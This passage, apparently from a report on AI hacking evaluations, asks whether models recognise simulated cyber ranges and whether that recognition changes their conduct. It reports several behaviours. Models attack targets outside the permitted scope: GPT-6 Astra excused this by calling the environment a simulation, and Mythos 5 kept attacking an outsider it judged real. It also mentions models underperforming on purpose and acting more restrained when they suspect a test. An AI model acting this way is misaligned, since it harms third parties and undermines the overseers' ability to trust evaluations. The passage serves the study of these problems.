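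The second clue is particularly relevant to background traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues considered the lookups ordinary, and many real programs do check a website every minute. A range whose simulated users act at regular intervals would give an agent many more such patterns to interpret, rightly or wrongly.

In more than half of their runs, most of the models considered whether online services were simulated. Most seldom stated that the results of their own commands were made up. GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and each of the others in fewer than 10%.

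RGCE should produce fewer of the kind of errors that GPT-6 Astra looked for. A real program on a virtual machine calculates a file's fingerprint correctly, whereas a language model that has to invent one can easily get it wrong. Souly and colleagues added tools for such calculations to their simulator because of its earlier mistakes. Certificates could be a bigger problem if RGCE signs them with its own authority, as Vatanen proposed, because an agent can check a signature with one command. Copies of famous websites are also risky because models have learned so much about the originals. To judge whether GitHub was real, Mythos 5 looked at the statistics for Linux, one of the best-known projects there.

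### Whether recognition changed what the models did

GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified attacking targets outside the test's permitted scope by saying it was in a simulation. Souly and colleagues thought this belief might have caused some of the attacks, but they could not say how many. A model may also decide to attack first and then look for a justification, which would fit GPT-6 Astra's miscounted fingerprint.

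Comparing models also does not establish whether models attack because they believe they are in a simulation. Mythos 5 rarely said that its results were made up, but it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra said so in most runs and tried in 32%. If that belief were the main cause of such attacks, GPT-6 Astra should probably have tried more often than Mythos 5, but the two models differ in many other respects.

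The replays of the July incident were a more direct test. A model on a long task periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the model was on the real internet. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

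So the instruction affected Mythos 5 much more than the evidence about what was real did. GPT-6 Astra also responded to instructions. In scenarios chosen because it often misbehaved in them, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. The environment was equally artificial in both versions, so belief in a simulation cannot fully explain the original attacks.

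Recognising the test may instead have made newer Anthropic models more restrained. They attacked outsiders much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or just better at recognising the test. The researchers also left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to be trustworthy.

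### When a model has no reason to act differently

A sceptic could reply that none of this matters much for an intrusion test. The evaluator tells the model to break in, so its task is the same whether or not the network is real. The model also usually knows that it is being tested. For example, AISI told the models in its scenarios that they were in a hacking competition, so background traffic could not have hidden this from them.

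The reply is sound when a test is meant to measure the most a model can do. Whether or not GPT-6.2 Astra thought Zero Energy looked artificial, it could not have solved the range 12 times without the necessary skill. Recognizing that the range is artificial could even make such a test more accurate, if a cautious model tries its hardest only when it is sure that nobody will get hurt.

A failure is harder to interpret, because a model can perform below its ability. Li and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in tests. Developers' safeguards and training may also lead some models to hold back, even when instructed to attack.

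The reply is weaker if the artefacts help the agent find a route. Mythos 5's reasoning was that exercise designers plant certain files to signal the intended route. That reasoning was wrong about the maintainer, but on a range with planted flaws it could lead an agent straight to one. The test would then be easier than attacking a real network with the same flaw.

The reply also doesn't hold for tests of stealth or restraint. An agent that thinks the hospital's staff are programs has less reason to work quietly, so a defender may catch it sooner than on a real network. The agent's beliefs about who is real could also affect whether it stays within its permitted targets. More realistic traffic might help there, but only if the agent's instructions don't also reveal that the hospital is fake.
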